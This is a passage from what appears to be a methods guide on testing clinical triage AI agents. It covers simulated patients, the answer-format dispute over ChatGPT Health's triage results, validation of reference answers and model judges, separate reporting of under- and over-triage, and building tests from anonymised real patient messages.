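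Simulated and real patients can also be compared on how their conversations develop. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations. Over 40% of the people stayed stuck on their problem throughout the first 16 turns, while most of the simulated patients had begun to move on by about the third. Testing an agent on such patients could therefore make it look like a better therapist than it is. The simulator's design mattered more than the size of its underlying model, and the benchmark's ranking of simulators agreed closely with the preferences of 20 mental health professionals.

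K-Bench, a benchmark for conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, checks its simulated patients by comparing them with recorded conversations. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) took 50 spoken conversations between real users and a mental health chatbot and converted short passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. They did the same for simulated patients and found substantial overlap. However, the original studies had excluded users at risk, so none of the 50 recordings were of people in danger. The comparison therefore doesn't test the realism of the 160 simulated patients, out of 200, whose cases involve a risk. Overlap between short passages also can't show whether patients reveal facts in a realistic order. Testers who use this method should first compare one half of the real conversations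 with the other, to learn how much difference is normal between people.

The remaining check is whether simulated scores predict human ones, as in Bean and colleagues' regressions. It is the most expensive check because it requires human participants, but a simulator can pass the other four and still fail this one. For example, the simulator may sound like a patient but give the agent facts that a real patient would have withheld.

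### Matching the check to the use

Few teams can afford all five checks, and not every use needs them.

| Use of the simulator | Check that matters most |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in an agent | A clinician compares each failed conversation with the case file |
| Testing slang and vague messages | Linguistic comparison with messages from the agent's own patients |
| Choosing between agents | Whether the ranking holds with other simulators, and with people on a sample of cases |
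| Forecasting how patients will fare | Whether simulated scores predict human scores, case by case |
| Training an agent | Whether people prefer or do better with the trained agent |

Simulators are most useful for finding faults, because a patient only has to be plausible, not typical, to expose one. If a simulated patient answers every question honestly and the agent still sends him to bed without asking about medicines, the agent has a real fault, even if the patient's English is stilted. Simulators tend to make conversations easier, so testers learn more from a failure than from a pass. A clinician still has to read the failed conversations, since the simulator may have wrongly denied a symptom or invented a fact.

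Finding rare faults takes many conversations. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of conversations, 30 human participants have about a one in four chance of exposing it at least once, while 300 simulated conversations have a 95% chance, as long as they differ enough to count as independent. Just as usefully, a tester can send the same simulated patient to an agent before and after an update, or remove the apixaban from the file and run the conversation again. The model playing the patient has to stay fixed for these comparisons. When Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the patient from GPT-4 to Mixtral, diagnostic accuracy fell from 52% to 46%.

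A tester choosing between agents should use several patient models, as Schmidgall and colleagues advise, since an agent's good results may depend on how one model behaves. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every area, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Agreement among simulators can't replace this step, because they may all have the same faults.

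A simulator used for training needs a stricter check than one used only for testing, because the agent adapts to whatever the simulator rewards. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained general-purpose assistants with different simulators and had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance, while one trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58%. The assistants trained with role-playing models also did much worse when tested with the simulator built from real messages, so testing an agent with a different simulator can reveal possible problems before a team recruits anyone.

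Simulators are most needed for rare emergencies, where they are also hardest to validate. It would be unethical to test an untried agent on a suicidal person, and a small clinic may wait years for a patient whose headache turns out to be a bleed around the brain. A simulator can present such patients hundreds of times without endangering anyone. Recordings of real patients to compare them with are scarce for the same reasons, so the best available check is to have clinicians who treat these emergencies question the simulated patients.

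## Choosing the answer format and grading the replies

After preparing the cases and patients, a tester has to decide what form the agent's answer may take and how to score it. Either choice can create or hide failures. The best evidence of this comes from a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026, as the health section of its chatbot.

### The ChatGPT Health test

A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 scenarios and turned each into two vignettes, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether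 friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, and choose one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. If it would normally ask a question, it had to choose a letter anyway. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, with these results:

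| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 52% in the bottom row covers only four vignettes about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged worsening asthma in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, each time by choosing C. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. Some explanations noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The team later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency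 room in all 128 responses.

Reassurance from friends or family had a strong effect, but only in the vignettes where the doctors had accepted two neighbouring levels. In those vignettes, the recommendation differed from the baseline in 13.3% of responses with the reassuring remark and 3.3% without it. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses fell below both acceptable levels. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with one right answer, the remark made no significant difference.

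### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

The journal published the study's peer review, in which reviewers had already raised most of the later objections. One reviewer wrote that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type, and that people in a real emergency are more likely to call 911. Another found the prompts unrepresentative and suggested letting the model answer freely, then mapping its replies onto the four levels. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 versions rarely changed the outcome, so the study had not really tested the product 960 times.

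In their response, Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the fixed format as a way to isolate the effects of race, gender and reassurance from differences in writing style. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations and confirmed they had not tried any other prompt. They also argued that the vignettes were a lenient test, because if the product misses half of emergencies when the information is complete and tidy, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that patients give.

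OpenAI argued the reverse, with a spokesperson telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Gizmodo, the company also said that either side may ask follow-up questions in real use, which can change the assessment of risk. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to test later versions of the product.

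### Changing the answer format

A group based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney put the objection to the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first posted results in March 2026. Five models answered 17 scenarios that a language model had written under a physician's direction. They chose the right level 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. The researchers then ran one asthma case 25 times per model in each format and counted how often the model recommended emergency care:

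| Model | Had to choose a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

So answering by letter caused three of the five models to fail where they did not when answering in their own words. But this is a single case, and in the broader comparison, the free-text condition removed both the answer letters and the exam's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

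In October 2026 the group added a stricter test, which used the original 60 vignettes and six models. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts, and the team replaced eight that fell short. This time the general advantage of free text disappeared:

| What the model received | How it answered | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
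| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original prompt, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their March framing, in which natural interaction "rescues" triage, does not hold in general. They also softened the title, which had attributed triage failure to format and "not model capability".

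The bottom two rows use identical messages, yet under-triage of the emergencies is 50% in one and 21% in the other. The ketoacidosis vignette without lab results accounts for much of the difference. When asked for a letter, the models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or checking wasn't possible. Two model judges had to convert each reply into a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring any conditions attached. One judge scored 9 of the 12 replies as C, and the other scored 6 as C.

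The scale is partly responsible because it has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer graded as under-triage recommended same-day care. If a tester counted same-day care as emergency care, under-triage in the bottom row would fall from 50% to zero, but some correct answers to less urgent cases would then count as over-triage.

Scoring may not explain the whole gap, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may have given different advice. The effect of format can also be unpredictable. When GPT-5.2 had to choose a letter, it usually missed the emergency in the group's own asthma case. But on the Mount Sinai asthma vignette without test results, it chose the emergency room in all 16 versions of the original prompt, and its free-text answers to patient-style rewrites scored lower.

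*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller open models on the same 60 vignettes. With patient-style messages, free-text answers raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. While the model was processing the case, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was weaker when the model had to pick a letter. This suggests that the answer format had little effect on how these models read the case and a larger effect on how they turned that reading into an answer, though the classifiers may have missed other differences in the reading.

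### Whether vignettes are too lenient or too harsh

Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different parts of a consultation. The Oxford experiment supports the Mount Sinai argument about what the agent is told, since models did much worse when members of the public relayed the cases. But the Mount Sinai data don't show that less information always leads to more under-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 47% of emergencies without objective findings and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the mildest cases, leaving out the findings raised over-triage from 34% to 95%. The data therefore don't justify calling 52% a lower bound on the real error rate.

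OpenAI's argument, which concerns what the agent may do with the information, is strongest where one question would settle the disposition, as with the man who hit his head in the kitchen and did not mention his blood thinner. A test that forbids questions measures how well an agent guesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched 720 free-text answers for typical phrases and found that 60% made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have, while 37% included a question for the patient. Grading such an answer as final ignores what would happen after the patient replied. Conditional advice still leaves work to the patient, who has to read it, find a glucose meter and act on the result, and the Oxford participants often failed to act on good advice.

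Neither argument establishes how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The Sydney group tested models through the programming interfaces that developers use, not the product, and no patients took part. The Mount Sinai log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.2, so good results from GPT-5.2 do not show that the product performs well. The two groups' figures are also hard to compare because the October test used only the plain version of each vignette, without a reassuring relative or an obstacle to care. The comparable figure for ChatGPT Health is one under-triaged case among the plain versions of the four emergency vignettes, rather than 52%.

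The 52% is best read narrowly, as evidence that ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave a patient with worsening asthma up to two days to see a doctor when tested in this format. The finding about suicidal patients depends less on the lettered answer options. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 versions without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results. Testing only the underlying model, or grading only the text of the reply, would have missed this problem.

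Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend an experiment that would address both arguments. The agent may ask questions, and the tester writes the patient's answers in advance and grades only the final disposition. Fixed answers avoid an overly helpful patient simulator. If some answers are "I don't know" or "I haven't got a meter", the test also covers patients who cannot supply what the agent needs. Until someone runs this experiment on a large scale, a tester can at least run every case with letter answers and again with free-text answers, and report both results.

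### Setting the reference answer

At Mount Sinai, one author collected guidelines for each scenario, and then he and two other physicians on the team independently chose the level of care. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

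A high kappa shows that the doctors on a panel agree with each other, but doctors outside it may still disagree. The three physicians worked from the same guidelines, which would have brought their answers closer together. When a physician on the Sydney team later reviewed a sample weighted towards difficult cases, her choice fell within the Mount Sinai range on fewer than half of the 15 contested cases. She did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. She was one doctor, and a co-author of the critique, so her view does not prove the reference answer for the asthma case wrong. But 28 of the 33 missed emergencies depend on that answer, so other doctors should review it.

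The Mount Sinai team also kept the emergency label on the symptoms-only asthma vignette after removing the findings they had used to justify it: raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and a poor result on a breathing test. A reference answer should follow from what the agent can see or find out by asking, so doctors need to label each version separately.

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) sets out SCARF, a reporting framework that also covers language models. For reference answers, it recommends two panels of physicians who rate the cases independently and then discuss disagreements until they reach consensus. Using two panels makes it less likely that one confident doctor will decide the answer, although a consensus can still hide uncertainty. Keeping the votes from before the discussion would let a tester report results separately for cases on which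 the doctors agreed from the start.

Accepting two neighbouring levels, as the Mount Sinai team did for half its vignettes, is another way to handle disagreement. It is fair to the agent, but it can make the test too easy. Of the 60 vignettes, 10 had C as the only right answer, and another 28 accepted C along with B or D. An agent that replied "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" to everyone would score

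$$\frac{10 + 28}{60} \approx 63\%$$

while missing every clear emergency. The models' scores of 79% to 84% look less impressive next to that figure. Results for cases with one right answer should therefore appear separately from results for cases with two.

### Checking the model judge

Free-text replies need a grader, usually a model judge when there are thousands of them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two judges, which disagreed on 11.5% of replies. The physician who reviewed the 15 contested cases always read the model's recommendation the same way as at least one judge. That is a lenient standard, because if one judge picks C and the other D, a doctor who picks either will match one of them. Still, the review suggests that the judges mostly identified the replies' recommendations correctly. There was more disagreement about what the replies should have recommended.

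To validate a judge, clinicians have to grade a sample of both flagged and passed replies without seeing its scores. In an invented example, a judge reads 1,000 replies and flags 60 as under-triage. Clinicians read all 60 and confirm 48. They also read a random 200 of the other 940 and find 6 cases of under-triage that the judge missed. The estimated total is

$$48 + 940 \times \frac{6}{200} \approx 76$$

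so the true rate is about 7.6% rather than 6%, and the judge caught only 63% of the under-triage. Its overall agreement with the clinicians would still be 96%, because most replies are fine and easy to pass. Kappa would be about 0.68, which gives a better warning. With only 6 misses in the sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 108. If that range is too wide to support a decision, clinicians need to read more of the replies that the judge passed.

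The judge's instructions need as much care as the agent's prompt. They should specify how to treat conditional advice such as "go to hospital if your glucose is high", since that choice alone can change whether a reply passes. The judge could record the main recommendation, any condition for more urgent care, and whether the patient could check that condition immediately. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* also tried a fifth label, "deferred", for replies whose advice depends on missing information. This label keeps such replies from counting as plain errors, but the tester must still decide when deferring is acceptable, as with clarifying questions.

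Letter answers also need checking, even though a simple program can read them. In a follow-up experiment with a different prompt, the Sydney group's program at first misread answers that contained formatting marks and recorded over-triage that had not happened. Reading about 20 raw replies from each model would probably reveal such a fault.

### Reporting under-triage and over-triage separately

Overall accuracy treats a missed emergency and an unnecessary appointment as equal errors. It also depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 5 of every 100 cases are emergencies, an agent that never sends anyone to hospital loses only 5 percentage points. Averaging the errors can also hide missed emergencies, because too much care for some patients offsets too little for others. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the levels of care from 1 to 4 and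 subtracts the right level from the chosen one, so too little care gives a negative score and too much gives a positive one. An agent that sends one emergency patient home (−3) and three healthy people to hospital (+3 each) averages +1.5, which looks like caution. The study therefore uses the share of missed emergencies as its main result and reports both kinds of error for each level.

An under-triage rate also needs a clear denominator. The ChatGPT Health data support all of these figures for cases with one right answer:

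| Responses counted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All main-test cases | 43 of 480 | 9.0% |
| Main-test cases needing care within 48 hours or immediately | 35 of 224 | 15.6% |
| All emergencies, including the four added later | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| Emergencies in the main test | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |

The top row includes patients who could safely stay at home and so could not be under-triaged. The third row combines two runs more than two weeks apart, and OpenAI may have updated the product between them. None of these figures is wrong, but readers could form very different impressions of the product if they saw only one.

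Over-triage can be just as easy to miss. ChatGPT Health sent patients to the emergency room in 21.9% of responses to cases that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, but Healthcare Brew wrote that it never sent patients there unless they had an emergency.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, gives a fuller report by listing exact matches, acceptable matches, both kinds of error, severe under-triage and replies with no clear recommendation. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an exact or acceptable answer in 88.7% of its 150 responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 75.3%. The difference in under-triage matters more to a clinic than the difference in overall scores. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% and Grok 4.1 22%.

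A model's stated confidence is a poor way to find dangerous errors. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence for all 23 emergencies they missed.

Under SCARF, testers should report accuracy for each level of care, the safety of the advice and the tendency to over-triage. They group advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Same-day care normally counts as non-emergency, but testers should repeat the analysis with it counted as an emergency or as its own level. Repeating it would have exposed the problem with the ketoacidosis replies.

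Two of SCARF's recommendations need adapting for language models. The first is to have several people enter each case and score the most common advice. If an agent correctly sends a patient to hospital in two runs out of three, a majority vote scores the case as fully correct, although a third of such patients would get the wrong advice. Reporting the share of correct runs avoids this. The second is to remove cases on which the better systems do no better than the weaker ones, since such cases often have a faulty reference answer. But the stronger models could also be making the same dangerous mistake, so a clinician should review each case before anyone deletes it.

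Kopka and Feufel also recommend at least 45 cases, drawn from real patients in proportion to the symptoms that people enter into such tools. Overall accuracy on such a sample gives some indication of performance in ordinary use. Emergencies will be scarce in it, so testers need to add more of them and report them separately.

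## Building a test from real patient interactions

An in-the-wild stress test uses messages that real patients sent, keeps their original wording, and deliberately includes difficult ones. Its main advantage is that it avoids guesswork about what patients would mention and how they would phrase it. The other tests rely on clinicians or language models to make those guesses, and they produce precise-looking scores even when the guesses are wrong.

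Real conversations can also reveal dangers that test designers would not think to include. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge rated about one in five as high-risk. For 5,657 conversations, the user's earlier chats contained relevant health information, so the judge graded the replies again with a summary of that history. About a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country. A workout plan that suits most people can harm someone who mentioned surgery a month earlier, and a set of isolated triage cases would not include that earlier message.

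These ratings need some caution, partly because the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, not a clinician. One of the researchers read 128 flagged conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but they did not check how many risky replies the judge had passed. Under the second set of instructions, the judge also had to assess whether the reply was safe for this particular user, which may have made it stricter whatever the history contained. Grading some replies with an invented history of good health would show how much of the rise came from the instructions.

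Real messages can be easier for a model than invented ones. GPT-5 did far better on CPB-Bench's natural dialogues than on contradictions that researchers had written. When a model fails on real messages, testers still need a perturbation test to identify the cause.

### Where to get the messages

| Source | What is realistic | Consent and access | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health forums | Patients' own words and follow-up questions, but written for strangers | Anyone can read the posts; few authors agreed to this use | People who want privacy or need help at once |
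| Telehealth consultations | A patient writing to a doctor, often with photos | The company controls access under its terms of use | People who can't use or pay for the service |
| Patient portal messages | A patient writing to their own clinic, which holds their medical record | The hospital has to approve the use | People without a regular clinic, and those who phone instead |
| Chatbot logs | People writing to a chatbot, as they would to a clinical agent | The company holds the logs, unless users donate or publish them | People who avoid chatbots; the outcome is also usually unknown |

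The length of patients' messages depends heavily on where they were collected. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) contains 2,437 conversations between patients and verified doctors on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, in which the patients' messages averaged 142 tokens, or roughly 105 words. Paruchuri and colleagues drew the 11,000 English conversations in their dataset, HealthChat-11K, from two public collections of chatbot logs. The average message in that dataset had 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and 55% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply. In the healthcare experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which logged 1,192 patient messages from 956 visits, 81.5% of conversations consisted of a single exchange. An agent that does well on forum posts has therefore had far more information than a typical chatbot user would give it.

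Chatbot logs are the closest match for most clinical agents, but companies rarely share the text. Microsoft's study of Copilot, by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, replaced each conversation with a short summary, and no researcher read the originals. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) turned common questions from Google's Gemini app into templates such as "Is it safe to take MEDICATION with my CONDITION?", which a model then filled in from health records. Both methods protect users and show what people ask about, but they remove the original wording, so the results can't be used to test for slang, typos or ambiguity. HealthChat-11K keeps the original wording and comes with code for reassembling the dataset.

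Portal messages come with more medical background. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from one US academic hospital, each with a summary of the patient's chart. The 10,105 patients were aged 18 to 80, and 64% were female. The researchers kept only messages that had received a written reply, so the most urgent messages are missing if staff responded to those by phone.

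Even when users donate their own chats, consent is complicated because some chats are about other people. In the Copilot study, one in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent, who may not have consented. Removing these conversations would protect the relatives but exclude carers from the test, although carers often have to describe symptoms they cannot feel. The ethics board that approves the study should explicitly decide whether to include these conversations. Donation also attracts some users more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a crowdwork site, and their Indian and Pakistani participants were disproportionately young and male.

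### Choosing ordinary and difficult cases

Testers usually filter out unusable records before sampling, and the filters can remove messages that a stress test needs. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,620 consultations from JD Health, a Chinese internet hospital. It excludes consultations with fewer than 5 or more than 30 turns, those in which one side sent more than half the messages, and those that the patient cancelled before any diagnostic exchange. These rules can exclude patients who ramble, type in bursts or give up. ThReadMed-QA includes only the 2,437 of 9,741 threads in which a doctor answered every question. In HealthChat-11K, the labelling model marked messages as out of scope when their classification was uncertain, and the researchers dropped conversations in which more than half the messages had that label. Some of those messages may have been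 health questions that were just hard to understand.

Each team had sensible reasons for its filters, but someone building a test of unclear language should read a sample of what each filter removes and put back the messages whose only problem is that they are messy.

The test then needs two samples. A random sample shows how the agent handles ordinary messages, and a deliberately chosen one covers rare emergencies and confusing accounts. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, developed a way to do both while tracking how common each kind of case is. They took a random 50,000 of 3.2 million assessments from Germany's on-call medical service, used a program to group similar ones, and kept 514 groups. The size of each group shows how many patients it represents. They normally dropped groups with fewer than 30 assessments,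 but kept 16 smaller ones made up entirely of emergencies.

Those 16 groups contained 257 assessments, or about 16 each. A random sample of 500 cases would have only about a 15% chance of including anyone from a group of that size:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{16}{50{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 15\%$$

The German team next produced one representative case per group, an approach that suits vignettes better than stress tests. Three quarters of these cases were artificial. On average, the representative cases had 4.3 more answered questions than the typical assessment in their group, and GPT-4.1 wrote them up as text. For a stress test, it would be better to draw real messages from each group and leave their gaps unfilled.

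A tester can find confusing accounts by looking for conversations in which the patient corrects an earlier statement, the doctor asks what the patient meant, or important history comes out only after the patient has asked for a diagnosis. Paruchuri and colleagues labelled each message by its purpose, which makes the last pattern easy to find. Cases that an agent has failed are also worth including, but choosing cases this way will make that agent look worse than other agents on the finished test.

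A common objection is that a test full of difficult cases exaggerates the risk. It does if the tester reports the raw average, but weighting can correct for this. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all messages and the agent fails a share $f_k$ of that group, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose that 5% of messages are difficult, and that an agent fails on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is $0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.9\%$. If half the messages in the test were difficult, the unweighted failure rate would be 11%. The weights for difficult and other messages have to come from the population that will use the agent, since callers to a German on-call service may have different problems from chatbot users.

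### How many cases the test needs

If an agent fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent cases is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure that occurs in 1% of cases, this gives $2.9957 / 0.01005 \approx 298.1$, so the test needs 299 cases.

| Failure rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
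|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

ThReadMed-QA's 238 test threads have about a 91% chance of including one that triggers a 1-in-100 failure. An agent that passes all 299 cases could still fail about 1% of the time. The 299 cases are enough to find such a failure but too few to estimate its rate precisely. If the agent fails once, its true failure rate could be anywhere from under 0.01% to nearly 2%.

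The 299 cases must all be ones in which the failure could happen. If an agent mishandles only patients on blood thinners, who send 2% of messages, a random sample would need about 15,000 messages to include 299 of theirs. The cases should also come from different people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's 15,555 conversations came from 754 users, or about 21 each, and one person's messages tend to be about the same illness and spelled the same way. The grader also has to detect the failure. If it catches only 63% of failures, like the judge in the earlier invented example, the tester would need about 475 cases.

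### Removing identities without tidying the language

Suppose the man who hit his head in the kitchen had written this:

> slipped in kitchen tues mornin n whacked my head. denise (wife) says go st marys but dr patel only started me on apixiban last thurs

A careful editor would change the names and nothing else:

> slipped in kitchen tues mornin n whacked my head. karen (wife) says go st annes but dr shah only started me on apixiban last thurs

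A language model told to anonymise the message might return this:

> Patient slipped on DATE and hit his head. NAME advised going to HOSPITAL. He recently started apixaban.

The last version protects him equally well but is useless for the test because it has lost the slang, the misspelt drug and the five days between the new prescription and the fall. Invented names are safer than blanks, because a real name the editor misses is harder to spot among fake ones. If a message contains full dates, the editor can move them all by the same number of days, which hides when things happened but keeps the intervals.

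The MedRealMM team used category labels instead of invented names, but their checking procedure is worth copying. A program searched for identifiers with a regular form, such as phone numbers, and a language model searched for less predictable ones. The team kept ages, symptoms and symptom durations. They blacked out faces and names in photos, and dropped cases in which the diagnosis depended on seeing the face. Reviewers then checked every case twice, once for leftover identifiers and once for lost medical meaning. A second reviewer rechecked a random 10% of cases and every case from sensitive departments such as mental health.

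Automatic redaction is not enough by itself. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 software-redacted conversations from the same donated collection that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used. A language model found personal health information in 21% of them and rated 3.6%, or about 6,500, as a high or extreme privacy risk, for reasons that included stigmatised conditions, direct identifiers and precise locations. Untidy writing probably makes redaction harder, since software may miss a surname in lower case or mistake a misspelt drug name, such as "apixiban", for a surname.

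Even after perfect redaction, a friend might recognise the patient's story. Anyone can paste a sentence from a forum post into a search engine and find the original account. A hospital can avoid much of this risk by running the test on its own systems and publishing only the method and the scores, but then outsiders cannot check the result. Supervised access for a few approved researchers is a reasonable compromise.

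These difficulties are the best argument for synthetic messages. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, point out that text with no real patient behind it needs no consent or redaction and can include any number of rare emergencies. But they also acknowledge that most studies in this field test their systems on more synthetic text, so there is little evidence on how well the results carry over to real communication. A few hundred real messages, kept private, could provide that evidence. If an agent does about as well on them as on a synthetic set, the tester has some reason to trust the synthetic set and can share it freely.

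### Attaching reference answers

Real patient messages don't come with an answer key, and the easiest substitute is the original doctor's reply. Munnangi and Savage use this approach in ThReadMed-QA, where GPT-4o compared each model's reply with the forum doctor's and marked it correct, partly correct or wrong. GPT-5, the best of five models, was fully correct in 41.2% of its replies, partly correct in 47.5% and wrong in 11.3%. A reply could be marked partly correct for omitting one warning sign that the doctor had mentioned, so the 41.2% does not mean that GPT-5 gave bad advice in most cases. Munnangi and Savage also did not measure how a second doctor would score against the first. For 47.4% of the questions, none of the five models was fully correct. Some of these questions were surely difficult, but others may have had an incomplete or unusual reference answer, so a clinician should review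 them.

MedRealMM shows how far a working doctor's reply can fall short. For each case, a language model drafted a rubric from the consultation and the original reply, and physicians sent it back for changes until they approved it. The MedRealMM team then had other physicians answer 200 of the cases with ample time and access to reference materials:

| Who replied | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ample time | 60.1 |
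| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Original doctors | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 |

A test that treated the original reply as perfect could therefore penalise an agent for improving on it. Across the full benchmark, the original doctors scored higher than all 19 models. The two strongest models, both versions of Claude, met more of the rubrics' positive criteria than the doctors did, but also made more of the errors that lost points. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the other models, because Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rubrics, starting from the doctors' replies.

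The patient's later diagnosis is another possible reference, but it is often unavailable. Many illnesses clear up before anyone diagnoses them, and some diagnoses are wrong. Of the 13,917 people who described their symptoms to Google's agent, only 1,228, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Breda and colleagues had clinicians review 517 of those conversations, which took more than 250 hours, or about half an hour per case.

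A diagnosis also doesn't determine the right disposition, since someone whose chest pain turns out to be heartburn may still have been right to go to hospital. Clinicians should therefore choose the disposition from what the patient had written at that point, without knowing the outcome, and use the diagnosis afterwards to look for mistakes. If the agent will remember earlier chats, the clinicians need to see those too. Cases they cannot agree on should stay in the test with several acceptable replies, because deleting them all would remove most of the ambiguous messages that the test is meant to cover.

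### Keeping the cases out of training data

An agent may do well on a case because its developer trained it on the same text. The posts in ThReadMed-QA were public and date from January 2015 to June 2023, so the tested models may have been trained on both the questions and the doctors' answers. That would tend to raise their scores, so it can't explain why the scores are low, but it could help some models more than others. Models are less likely to have been trained on the MedRealMM consultations, which were private and took place in 2025 and 2026, but this will become more likely as the dataset spreads. Its terms of use require anyone who reports results to disclose whether a model was trained on the cases, but they do not ban such training altogether.

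A tester can keep part of the test unpublished, add messages newer than the agent's training data, and use only services whose contracts forbid training on what customers send. A team that also trains its own agent has to split the data by patient rather than by message. The hospital dataset has about 14 conversations per patient, so a random split would put many patients in both the training and test sets.

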